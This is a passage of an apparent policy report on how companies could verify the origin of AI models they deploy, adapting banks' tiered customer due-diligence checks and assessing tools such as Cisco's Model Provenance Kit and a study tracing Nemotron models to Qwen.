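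A deployer that did all this would know much more than the EU requires. But the profile lets the deployer decide how much evidence is enough, so a company could write "Composer 2, accessed through Cursor" in its inventory and reasonably believe it had followed the advice.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks buy a lot of predictive software, including systems used to detect money laundering, and supervisors have long worried about banks trusting models they don't understand. In April 2021 American regulators issued a statement about models used for anti-money-laundering work. Its main point, quoted in Kaufman Rossin's *Managing AI Model Risk In Financial Institutions* (2025), is that banks remain "ultimately responsible" for complying even when they use third-party models. The regulators said it was good practice for banks to get enough information from the vendor to understand how the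 model works, make sure it performs as expected, and fit its use to their own risks.

Kaufman Rossin, an accounting firm that advises banks on this, adds that documentation should let a knowledgeable outsider recreate the model without seeing its code. That may be realistic for a formula that scores transactions, but nobody could recreate a language model with a trillion weights from its paperwork, however thorough. The firm also concedes that vendors may be reluctant to share information, or unable to explain it in a way that banks and regulators understand.

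In June 2023 the main US bank regulators published broader guidance on suppliers of all kinds. They told banks to look harder at suppliers that support critical activities, and to consider how far a supplier relies on subcontractors. Guidance doesn't have the force of law, but bank examiners can raise concerns about how a bank manages its suppliers, so banks tend to take it more seriously than a technology company would take NIST's advice. The guidance is also the closest existing equivalent to due diligence for models. But supervisors want to know whether the vendor is reliable and the model works, and a model can pass both tests even if the vendor doesn't disclose which base model it was built on.

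Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, including details of subcontractors that support important functions. A hosted model would normally appear in the register through the contract with its host. If a bank's engineers download free weights and run them on the bank's servers, there may be no contract to register.

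The table compares these rules by what a company has to do about origin and whether the demands rise with the risk.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What companies must do about origin | Does it vary with risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Yes, on the model's provider | The provider documents the model and publishes a training summary; builders need not check either | Stricter for the most powerful models, lighter for open-source ones |
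| EU AI Act, builders of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Agree with suppliers on information; record the pre-trained systems used | Applies only to high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, users of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing | Applies only to high-risk uses |
| US defence ban on DeepSeek | Yes | Keep DeepSeek's models out of defence work | No, apart from waivers |
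| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | On contractors, once in a contract | Prefer American models; pass duties down the supply chain | Applies where a language model processes government data |
| NIST generative AI profile | No | Record underlying models; assess suppliers | Yes |
| US bank guidance, 2021 and 2023 | No, but examiners look at how banks manage suppliers | Understand and test vendors' models | Yes |

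Where the binding rules vary with risk, their duties mostly either apply or don't. An EU company building a tool to screen job applicants has a long list of duties, while one building a coding assistant has almost none, even if the assistant can read all its customers' code. FATF's approach is more gradual, since every customer gets some checks.

### Who hears about a suspect model?

AI models have no equivalent of the financial intelligence unit, although the EU has some partial channels.

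Under Article 26, a user who has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. Users must also report serious incidents. Because these duties concern harm, a company that discovered an undisclosed base model in its recruitment software would not have to tell anyone unless it also thought the software posed such a danger.

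Builders have a separate right to complain to the Commission's AI Office about the provider of a general-purpose model, for instance if the documentation never arrived. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. Both kinds of complaint are optional, and a builder may be reluctant to complain about a supplier it depends on. Banks must report and can't tell the customer, so they avoid some of that awkwardness.

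The American channels are voluntary. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for companies that want to share information about AI-related security incidents and weaknesses. The playbook could cover a backdoor, but it doesn't obviously cover a model that is merely mislabelled. Banks' suspicious activity reports don't fill this gap, because they concern possible crimes by customers and others, not doubts about a software supplier. Fynn posted the Composer 2 discovery on X, and the companies responded within a day. That worked well for a famous product, but few people would notice a similar post about an obscure one. No official body collects such posts to see whether the same base model keeps appearing under different names.

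### What the House committees found and proposed

Congress has made the fullest official attempt to find out which AI models companies use. In April 2026, two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, began a joint investigation. They wrote first to Anysphere about Composer 2 and to Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb had publicly called "fast and cheap" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They added DoorDash to the investigation in July.

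Over seven months the committees requested documents, reviewed internal evaluation records, and received briefings from all three companies. They also received classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with agencies, researchers and industry. They published their findings on 20 November. Bot Mutiny notes that the committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". It found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed. The committees chose these companies because their use of Chinese models was already known or suspected, so the cases can show how such use works but not how common it is.

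The committees' first finding was that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. IANS points out that spending figures reveal little, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. Services that route requests to different models give a partial view. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, cites data from one of them, OpenRouter, in which 60% of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the total, because they leave out models that companies run on their own servers. But the 60% share could also be too high for the economy as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models and are unlikely to be typical.

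Even a cooperative company could give only a partial count. DoorDash's figure of 25 Chinese model families left out any that had cost less than $5,000 to run. That cut-off is sensible for accounting but less useful for security, because a small model that reads sensitive records may cost very little.

The committees made 12 recommendations to Washington in five groups, one of them headed "Know What Is Running". The two proposals closest to that heading are a standard for model provenance, which would establish what a seller has to disclose about where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a product. According to IANS, the list is meant to help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. A third proposal, for systematic government evaluation of Chinese models, would help buyers decide what to do once they knew where a model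 came from.

The bill of materials has a precedent in ordinary software, where a similar list records a program's components and how they relate to each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* points out that most cybersecurity programmes start by identifying components. Software components are usually easier to list than an AI model's, though, because a program either contains a piece of code or doesn't. Anyone writing the provenance standard would have to decide whether Nemotron models with an American base but training examples written by Qwen should list Qwen, and how many generations back a list should go.

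The chairmen also proposed two bans on Chinese models. One would cover federal agencies' systems and contractors' work for them, with a few waivers, and the other would cover the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. The second fits the risk-based approach better. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they had accepted that companies have practical reasons to use these models, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". The federal ban would depend only on a model's nationality, so a Chinese model that tidies up meeting notes on an isolated government server would need a waiver just like one that reads intelligence files.

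Companies cannot prevent some AI dangers by checking the models they use. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The institutions could still have been victims even if they had vetted every model they used themselves.

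None of the 12 recommendations binds a company unless Congress or an agency acts on it. The proposed bans would still let Airbnb use Qwen in its customer-service assistant. For a private company outside government work and critical infrastructure, the practical change would be the bill of materials, which the company could use to see what it was buying and decide how much that mattered.

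## How would light, standard and enhanced checks work for AI models?

A company could check a model's origin the way a bank checks a customer, without a new law. It could work out an equivalent for each of the bank's checks and check more thoroughly where a mistake would do more damage. Several people have already proposed parts of such a scheme.

*Know Your Model (KYM)* (Roszel, Hilger and colleagues, 2021) draws on banks' know-your-customer rules and sets out 20 guidelines on what the creators of an AI system should record, including the source of their data and the steps of development. The guidelines are for people who make models, who decide for themselves which ones matter most. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) is mainly about the accounts and passwords that AI agents use inside companies, but part of its framework covers the models themselves and includes a model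 bill of materials. The Institute for Security and Technology wants bills of materials to cover the datasets, software and services in a product as well. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) is about vetting the customers of cloud companies rather than AI models.

None of these proposals offers light, standard and enhanced checks for a company that wants to know where a model came from, and no published scheme seems to. The untested scheme below combines their ideas with the banking rules.

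### Translating the banking checks

A bank first finds out who the customer claims to be and checks the claim against independent documents. For a model, the company identifies the publisher and the exact file. It records who released the model and confirms that the download page belongs to that publisher, for example by following a link from the publisher's own website. It also records the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file, even slightly. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend hash checks. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it can't show whether one model was derived from another, because a renamed derivative has a different hash.

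A company using a hosted model has no file to check. It can record the provider, the full version name and the date, and ask the provider to give notice before changing anything.

Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner, and the company looks for the base model. In the terms of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it needs to know what the model is and what modifications people have made since its original release. The company can follow a sequence like the one FATF gives banks:

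1. It reads the documentation, or asks the supplier, for the name of the base model.
2. If the supplier won't name one, or the company doubts the answer, engineers look for technical evidence, such as a close match with another model's weights or behaviour.
3. If they still find nothing, the company records the base model as unknown.

If a bank can't identify the people who own or control a customer, it can record the customer's senior managing official instead. A company that can't trace a model's origin has no equivalent person to record, and that gap is a reason to examine the model more closely or limit what it can do.

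FATF's 25% ownership threshold has no sensible equivalent for AI models. A developer can measure the share of computing power that went into the base, but, as with Composer 2, nobody can infer from that share which traits of the base survived. It is simpler to follow the chain back to a model that its developer trained from scratch, and to list every parent if a developer merged several models. Following the chain can be difficult. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models, holds more than two million of them, and cites research showing that the links between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

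A bank may then ask about source of funds or source of wealth. For a model, source of funds corresponds to the data and teacher models the developer used in the latest round of training, and source of wealth corresponds to everything the base model learned before that. A supplier that did the latest round itself should be able to describe it, but may know nothing about the earlier training.

Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the structured part of their listing, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), although other publishers may describe their data in ordinary text. The paper recommends comparing the licences of the declared datasets with the model's own licence, and counting missing information as a risk signal. That advice is sound for an important deployment, but if applied to every model, the missing-information signal would flag more than nine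 in ten, so light checks shouldn't depend on it.

Teacher models also matter for legal reasons, because some licences forbid using a model or its outputs to train a competing model, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). A bill of materials would be the natural place to list the teachers. Two formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can represent the whole chain from dataset to application, but *Don't Trust the Label* notes that no tool fills them in automatically.

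A bank also asks what an account is for. A company deploying a model has to ask itself what the model will do, what data it will read and what it can change. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a registry that records, for each AI agent, a named human owner, a business purpose, the systems it can reach and a review date. The same entry would work for any deployed model. This check is easier for a company than for a bank, because a customer can lie about why they want an account, while the company decides which systems to connect to the model.

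Finally, banks monitor accounts and keep records. Similarly, a company would re-check a model when something important changes, and keep its evidence so that it could later identify which products contained a faulty model.

### Rating a model

Legal and licence restrictions come before any rating. Good documentation won't make a model acceptable for a use that the law or its licence forbids. For example, the law bars Pentagon contractors from using DeepSeek's models in defence work. Where no ban applies, the publisher's nationality matters less. Cooley recommends looking at a developer's ownership and jurisdiction as part of ordinary diligence, but advises against treating foreign origin as a bar to adoption.

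The company then gives the deployment two scores.

| Score | Uncertainty about origin | Harm possible in the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher is known and documents the model's history, and independent evidence supports the account | Staff can easily spot and undo mistakes; the model can't send data out or act on other systems |
| 2 | The publisher is known, but the history has gaps or rests on the publisher's word | The model deals with the public, or reads personal or confidential data, but people or software limits stand between it and serious harm |
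| 3 | The base model or publisher is unknown, or the evidence contradicts the stated history | The model could cause serious or irreversible harm before anyone stepped in |

A harm score of 1 means light checks, 2 means standard checks and 3 means enhanced checks. An uncertainty score of 3 moves the deployment up one tier, unless it is already at the top. Uncertainty scores of 1 and 2 don't change the tier, but checks are quicker at 1 because the company already has good evidence.

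Averaging the two scores would be simpler, but it would rate very different models the same. For example, a model of unknown origin that sorts files on an isolated computer could score 3 for uncertainty and 1 for harm, while a thoroughly documented model that can shut down a factory could score 1 and 3. Both average 2, and multiplying the scores gives 3 for both. Yet the first model can do little damage whatever its history, while the second can do a lot even if everything in its documentation is true.

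An average would also let paperwork offset danger. If a supplier sent the factory owner a convincing history for a model of unclear origin, the model's uncertainty score would drop from 3 to 1 and its average from 3 to 2, even though it could still shut down the factory.

The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines, which Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, adopted that year, address similar problems with scoring. Banks may weight risk factors differently, but the weights must not make it impossible for any customer to count as high-risk, and profit must not influence the rating. For a company checking AI models, this means that a model's low price shouldn't lower its risk score. Staff must be able to override an automatic score, as long as they document the reason. A bank that buys its scoring software must understand how the software combines the factors, which would be a good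 rule for companies that buy automated ratings of models.

Letting harm set the tier seems to conflict with a guideline that tells banks not to let a single factor unduly influence the weighting, but the harm score already takes several factors into account. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest scoring an agent's requests for access partly on how sensitive the data is and how hard the action would be to reverse. They note that even reading data can be irreversible if the information then reaches the wrong person. A company could score each factor from 1 to 3 and use the highest as its harm score. Banking rules also always require enhanced checks for some customers, such as foreign politicians, however good their other answers are.

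American bank regulators similarly separate a model's quality from the importance of its job. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the regulators' 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, distinguishes inherent risk, which comes from things like complexity and poor input data, from "materiality", which depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on the model and for what purpose. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, watch how it performs and look out for changes that could make it important. The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, so it is a precedent only for the method.

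### What each tier involves

As in banking, every deployment gets every check, and the tier decides how far each one goes.

| Check | Light | Standard | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and file | Record the publisher, version and any hash | Confirm that the publisher's account is genuine and compare hashes | Get a digitally signed file, or the host's written commitment to a named version |
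| Base model | Note what the publisher states | Ask the supplier to name every base model and explain gaps | Trace the chain to a model trained from scratch; compare the answer with technical evidence |
| Training data and teacher models | Read the licence and model card for restrictions | Ask about the latest round of training | Ask about the whole chain; test for hidden behaviour |
| Use and access | Confirm the limits on what the model can read and do | Test it on realistic examples; list everyone who receives the data | Test it in a copy of the live system; require human approval for irreversible actions |
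| Sign-off | Manager responsible for the system | Security or risk lead from outside the team that wants the model | Senior executive, after an independent review |
| Routine re-check | Yearly | Every six months | Every three months, and before each update |

The intervals are suggestions, and a company whose systems change slowly could reasonably choose longer ones. How well the origin checks work is a separate problem, and some of them need access to the model's weights.

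It matters who approves a model because the team that wants it has usually already decided that it is useful. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get something changed. Enhanced checks on a model have at least one precedent. Deloitte's *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models* describes a financial firm whose risk committee hired Deloitte to review a supplier's machine-learning model before it would approve a plan to develop products with that supplier. Outside assessors can save a company work, though the company still has to decide whether to trust them.

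### Three deployments

The companies in these examples are invented. The hours are illustrations of the rough scale of the work, not measurements.

A property-management firm wants to sort 40,000 scanned documents into folders. It downloads a small open-weight model and runs it on a computer with no network connection. The model suggests a folder for each document, and the software copies the file there without changing the original. The model's publisher names the base model but doesn't list the training data. The firm scores the deployment 2 for uncertainty and 1 for harm, so light checks are enough.

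An IT technician records the publisher, version, hash and stated base model, reads the licence, and confirms that the computer is offline and the software can't delete anything. The IT manager signs off. The whole job might take an hour.

If the publisher hadn't named a base model, the uncertainty score would be 3 and the firm would have to do standard checks. Picking a different model would probably be better. If the firm later let the software delete what looked like duplicates, the harm score would rise to 2, or to 3 if the firm had no backups and was legally required to keep the documents.

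The second company is an online furniture shop that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries. The shop uses a large developer's model over the internet. The assistant can read names, addresses and orders, and it can draft a refund for an employee to approve. The developer says it trained the model itself but describes the training data only in general terms, and the shop can't inspect the weights. Both scores are 2, so the shop does standard checks.

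The shop confirms which legal entity it is contracting with and which version of the model it will get. It asks the developer about base models, teacher models and data, and whether the developer will train on customers' messages. It also lists the other firms involved. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) counts everyone who influences the final output as part of the AI supply chain, including hosts and firms that supply data while the system is running. Here, that would include the delivery company whose tracking information the assistant repeats to customers.

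Employees then try the assistant on a few hundred old enquiries. The head of information security signs off, rather than the head of customer service, who wants the assistant. The shop might spend 12 hours in total: three on documents and the contract, two on tracing where the data goes, five on testing and two on writing up the decision. The developer's contract may offer some protection if things go wrong. Cooley points out that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no such protection from anyone.

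If the assistant could pay refunds without approval, the harm score might rise to 3, depending on whether the software capped the amounts. The shop would also need enhanced checks if it bought the service from a reseller that refused to name the model. The shop could reduce the harm score to 1 and do light checks if it removed the assistant's access to customer records and let only staff use it, since they could check each answer against the delivery policy before replying to a customer.

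The third company makes scheduling software for hospitals. A supplier offers it a coding agent, an AI system that can write and run code and install it on the servers hospitals are using. The supplier calls the underlying model its own but won't say whether it started from somebody else's. An engineer finds technical signs that the model is a renamed derivative of another model but can't tell which one. Both scores are 3.

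In an enhanced check, the company first asks the supplier again. A supplier worried about competitors might name the base model under a confidentiality agreement. The company's engineers compare any answer with the technical evidence, ask about each later round of training, and test the agent in a copy of the hospital system with fake patients and passwords. They also design limits, such as blocking the agent from installing code that a person hasn't reviewed.

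The company might spend 80 hours on the check, with 10 on the supplier and contract, 25 on the model's origin, 30 on testing, 10 on the access limits and 5 on review and sign-off. The chief information security officer would review the evidence, and the executive responsible for the hospital product would decide. If the base model were still unknown after the check, the company should refuse to give the agent access to live systems.

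Enhanced is the highest tier, but the company could move the agent to a lower one. If the company required a person to approve every change, the harm score would fall to 2, but the agent would still need enhanced checks because its base model is unknown. If the supplier also named the base model and the technical evidence supported this, the uncertainty score would fall too, and standard checks would be enough. Naming the base model without limiting the agent's access would leave the agent in the enhanced tier.

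Using tiers could greatly reduce the time a company spends on checks. As a rough example, checking 25 models for 80 hours each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If 15 of them needed light checks, eight standard and two enhanced, the total would be 271 hours.

### When to check again

A bank updates its records as a customer's circumstances change, and a model can change much faster than a customer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes audit guidelines for companies that develop models. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) directs auditors to look for policies that trigger a new audit after updates, retraining or a shift in how people use the model. A company that adopts someone else's model could use the same triggers and add a few of its own:

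- **The supplier releases a new version.** The company asks what changed and whether the base model is still the same. Cursor, for instance, could have switched to a different base between versions of Composer.
- **Someone modifies the weights.** This includes changes the company makes itself. Fine-tuning and compression leave the base model the same, so the company only has to add the new step to the record, save the new hash and repeat the tests. Merging brings in at least one other model, so the company also has to check where that model came from.
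- **The host changes.** The weights may be identical, but a new firm receives the data, possibly in another country. It may also run a compressed version under the same name.
- **The model gets a new job or more access.** The origin hasn't changed, but the harm score may have.
- **New information comes out.** Somebody may discover a backdoor in the base model, for example, or the publisher may tighten the licence for later versions.

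The company doesn't have to repeat every check when something changes. After a change of host, it would review the contract and the flow of data but have little reason to investigate the training data again. For a model on the company's own servers, software can check that its hash hasn't changed every time the model loads. For a hosted model, the company can regularly send the same set of test questions and investigate if the answers change noticeably. A change may have an innocent cause, such as new settings, but the provider should be able to explain it.

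Sometimes a company can't wait for the checks. Banks may finish verifying some customers after opening the account. Federal Reserve guidance similarly lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before it has finished validating it, if the bank limits the use or monitors the model more closely, and tells the people involved about the limitations. A software firm could likewise run a new model on test data while it waits for the supplier's answers.

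The record of base models is most useful when something goes wrong. If researchers found a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, a company would have to find every product in which it used that model or a derivative. Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* recommends an inventory of source repositories, base models where known, locations and the business functions each model supports. Without the base-model entry, the company would have to search by name and would miss renamed derivatives. The base model is therefore worth recording even in the light tier, where nobody verifies it. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should also consider risk across all their models together, because a shared weakness could affect several at once.

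### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank can ask a customer for an explanation. A company can question a model's publisher, but it can't rely on the model's own answers, since a chatbot may name the wrong maker. The publisher may not have the information either. Roszel and colleagues describe earlier research in which developers struggled to fill in fact sheets about their own AI systems, partly because they couldn't remember the details of how they had built them.

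Customers also have a legal identity that somebody else vouches for, such as a person's government-issued passport or a company's entry in a public register. Models have no equivalent, and one person can publish the same weights under ten names. There is also no single party behind a model comparable to the beneficial owner of a shell company. One firm may have trained the base model, a second fine-tuned it, a hobbyist merged it with another model and a cloud company compressed it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk. The others may keep information confidential, they may not realise they created a risk, or the risk may come from the combination of their work. Asking more questions helps with the first problem but does little about the other two.

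The most important difference is that a model's risk depends mostly on its use, so a company has to rate each deployment, whereas a bank rates each customer. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. The model that sorts the property firm's documents might need only light checks there, but the same file could need enhanced checks if it were used to write code for a hospital server. A supplier therefore can't honestly sell a model as "low-risk" without knowing what the buyer will do with it.

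A company can often make a doubtful model much safer by disconnecting it from anything important. This may take an afternoon when tracing the base model would take a week. Banks can do something similar only to a limited degree, because capping a suspicious customer's transactions doesn't change the customer's intentions. For example, if the supplier of the coding agent never names the base model, the hospital software company could still let the agent write throwaway prototypes on an isolated machine. The harm score would then be 1 and the uncertainty score 3, so the agent would need only standard checks.

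## Can a model's claimed origin be verified?

A company can only partly verify a model's claimed origin. It can check that a file it downloaded is the one the publisher released, and if it has the weights, it can often tell whether one model descends from another. For most other details, including the training data, it depends on what the publisher chooses to disclose. In enhanced checks, engineers compare a supplier's answer with technical evidence, so the reliability of that evidence matters.

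### Hashes and signatures

A hash can confirm that the company has the file listed on the download page, but an attacker who took over that page could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature protects against this because the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and an attacker without that key can't forge a valid signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

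Like a hash, a signature doesn't show how the publisher made the file. If Anysphere had released Composer 2's weights and signed them, the signature would have confirmed that the file came from Anysphere, but customers still wouldn't have known about Kimi.

Ordinary software can come with better evidence of its origin. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, for example, is a free tool for comparing models, available on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. Its PyPI page lists the hash of each file, along with a signed record of the code and the automated process that produced it. A user who doubts the package can rebuild it from the code.

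Verifying a large language model's claimed origin by repeating its training is impractical, because that could cost millions of dollars. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that many model-sharing sites offer little cryptographic assurance about a model's origin, training data or later changes.

Some people want to extend signatures to AI. C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for signed labels on photos and videos, explains in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* how similar labels could reveal tampering with datasets and models. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes signing every stage from the training data to each individual output. The proposal is an internet draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Even a complete chain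 of signatures would show only who made each statement and that nobody had altered it since, so a developer could still sign a false list of datasets.

### What the publisher writes down

Model cards and bills of materials record what the publisher says about a model, and some of these statements deserve more trust than others. A developer who writes "built on Qwen" takes on licence duties and may face awkward questions, so they have little reason to make the claim falsely, except perhaps to benefit from a famous model's reputation. "Trained from scratch" is a more flattering claim and harder to check. Cisco points out that the sites hosting models often don't verify such claims, and that the model may be a modified copy of someone else's. A company with limited time for technical tests should focus on models that are claimed to be original and those whose model cards leave the base model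 blank.

### How Cisco's kit compares two models

Cisco sells security products, including some for AI, so it benefits if companies worry about where their models came from. But it has published the kit's code, and anyone can rerun its tests.

The kit works on models built on the transformer design, which includes almost all current language models, as long as the weights are available. It first reads the file that describes each model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. If the two descriptions match closely enough, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" without using the weights in its verdict. This takes milliseconds. If the architectures don't settle the matter, the kit takes five measurements from the weights:

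- **Distances between words.** A model stores a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The kit checks whether the same tokens lie close together in both models. Cisco says this pattern is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning.
- **Sizes of the word lists.** The overall size of each token's list partly reflects how often the token appeared in training.
- **Normalisation layers.** These small layers keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
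- **Energy by layer.** The kit measures the overall size of the weights in each layer and compares how it rises and falls through the two models.
- **Direct comparison.** The kit compares samples of weights from corresponding layers. Models trained separately should show almost no correlation.

The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.75 is a high-confidence match, 0.65 or below is no match, and anything between is a weak match. If the kit can't take one of the measurements, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the others. It also compares the models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, but leaves the result out of the score because unrelated developers often use the same tokenizer.

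The architecture check is the kit's weak point. Cisco says that an architecture file can't show whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones, and that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use many of the same building blocks. A "Confirmed Match" may therefore mean only that two models have the same design. Companies should look at the kit's separate score for the weights.

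A company that has no particular base model in mind can scan a model against Cisco's database, which covers about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. Cisco warns in its notes for the database on Hugging Face that new or rare architectures may not match anything until Cisco adds them. A scan that finds no match doesn't show that the developer trained the model from scratch.

### How often the kit is wrong

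Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. Help Net Security reports an accuracy of 96.4% and an F1 score of 0.963, a measure that takes account of both missed and false matches. The kit was right about 98.1% of the pairs it called related, and it found 94.6% of all the related pairs. Cisco counts four errors in total, and the percentages imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

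Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four much narrower layers, or rebuilding a model's whole vocabulary. That can explain the three misses but not the false match between two unrelated models, since neither is an altered version of the other.

One false match in 56 pairs is a rate of 1.8%, but with so few pairs the true rate could easily be different. If it were about 8%, a test of this size would still produce at most one false match about one time in 20.

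The difference matters when a company checks a model against a long list, such as the catalogue of 184 models Cisco used in a later study. A company that compared its model with 184 unrelated ones should expect about three false matches at a false-match rate of 1.8%, and about 15 at 8%. If the catalogue also included the real base model, roughly one match in four would be correct at the lower rate and one in 16 at the higher.

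Actual results may be better than this. The kit skips models of very different sizes and ranks its results, and Cisco says that related pairs mostly score close to 1. Cisco also included difficult unrelated pairs, such as models that copy another's architecture but not its weights, so ordinary pairs may cause fewer errors. But Cisco used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to decide how much each measurement should count, and tools usually do worse on examples their makers didn't use to tune them. None of the difficult cases Cisco lists involved a developer trying to hide the base model. A scan is therefore good for drawing up a shortlist of possible base models, but a company should compare the most likely ones individually and ask the supplier about them.

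### What counts as proof?

A similarity score is useful only if people agree on what makes two models related. Under Cisco's definition, the Model Provenance Constitution, two models are related if one was trained starting from the other's weights, distilled from the other, mechanically changed from the other (for example by compression or merging), or copied exactly. A chain of such steps also counts. Sharing an architecture, a tokenizer or training data does not make models related. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights are therefore unrelated, even though they have the same maker and name.

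The Constitution accepts three kinds of evidence of a model's origin. The first is official documentation that names the parent model and explains how the developer derived the new one. The second is verification from the model files, by matching hashes, comparing layers or running a script that reproduces the derivation. The third is outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Similar names and architectures aren't enough, and Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity isn't enough on its own either. It isn't obvious where to draw the line between a layer-by-layer comparison, which counts, and a high similarity score, which doesn't.

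In doubtful cases the Constitution treats the models as unrelated. Cisco argues that a false accusation can lead directly to a licensing dispute or a security alert, while other checks may catch a missed relationship. That is sensible for a company about to accuse a developer of copying. A deployer only needs to decide how much to trust a model, so in doubtful cases it should record the base model as unknown, even if an auditor following the Constitution would record "unrelated".

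Definitions can also change the answer to a legal question. NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek release, which DeepSeek had made by distillation into a Qwen model. Chang and colleagues class the NVIDIA model as Qwen-based because its weights began as Qwen's, but under the Constitution it is also related to DeepSeek's model. A Pentagon contractor that must keep DeepSeek's AI out of its defence work would need legal advice before using AceReason-Nemotron-7B.

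### The Nemotron and Qwen study

Chang and colleagues tested whether signs of a base model survive after another company trains it further and releases it under a new name. They sorted the Nemotron models by the base NVIDIA documents for each, then checked whether two independent methods agreed.

Cisco supplied a catalogue of 184 models and the kit's weight score, without the architecture check. That score measures the weights themselves. VAIL used a catalogue of 1,159 models and a method that measures the models' behaviour instead. It gives each model the same fixed input and records the score the model assigns to every possible next token. It then summarises how the model turns input into scores as a short list of numbers, and compares those lists between models.

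For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's, and counted how many were Qwen models. For each catalogue, they then compared the average share of Qwen models in these groups with Qwen's share of the whole catalogue. If ancestry made no difference, the two shares should be about the same.

| Base weights, according to NVIDIA | Average Qwen share of the most similar models, Cisco | Average Qwen share of the most similar models, VAIL |
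|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models, from 7% to 33%) | 28.1% (27 models, from 0% to 54%) |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% (9 models, from 7% to 33%) | 20.4% (10 models, from 1% to 38%) |
| Llama | 0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models, from 0% to 18%) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Qwen models were neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotrons 1.74 times as often as expected by chance in Cisco's catalogue, and 1.89 times as often in VAIL's. Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. Such a clear ordering almost never appeared in 100,000 random shuffles of the group labels in each catalogue. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, didn't have unusually many Qwen neighbours under either method.

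The result is weaker for the Nemotron family as a whole. Qwen models appeared 1.46 times as often as expected in VAIL's catalogue and 1.27 times as often in Cisco's, but the margin of error for Cisco's figure just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The two methods disagreed most about the models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights. These models had about the expected number of Qwen neighbours under Cisco's method but noticeably more under VAIL's. Perhaps they learned to behave like Qwen by training on text Qwen generated, without inheriting any of its weights. The paper mentions this explanation, but differences between the catalogues, the methods or the samples could also account for the disagreement.

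For a company with one model to check, the ranges matter more than the averages. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one Nemotron with Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours, while one built on NVIDIA's own weights had 38. In Cisco's catalogue, the two kinds of Nemotron had identical ranges. A buyer therefore couldn't tell whether a model came from Qwen by counting the Qwen models among its neighbours. Comparing the model directly with a suspected parent might work better, but the study didn't test that.

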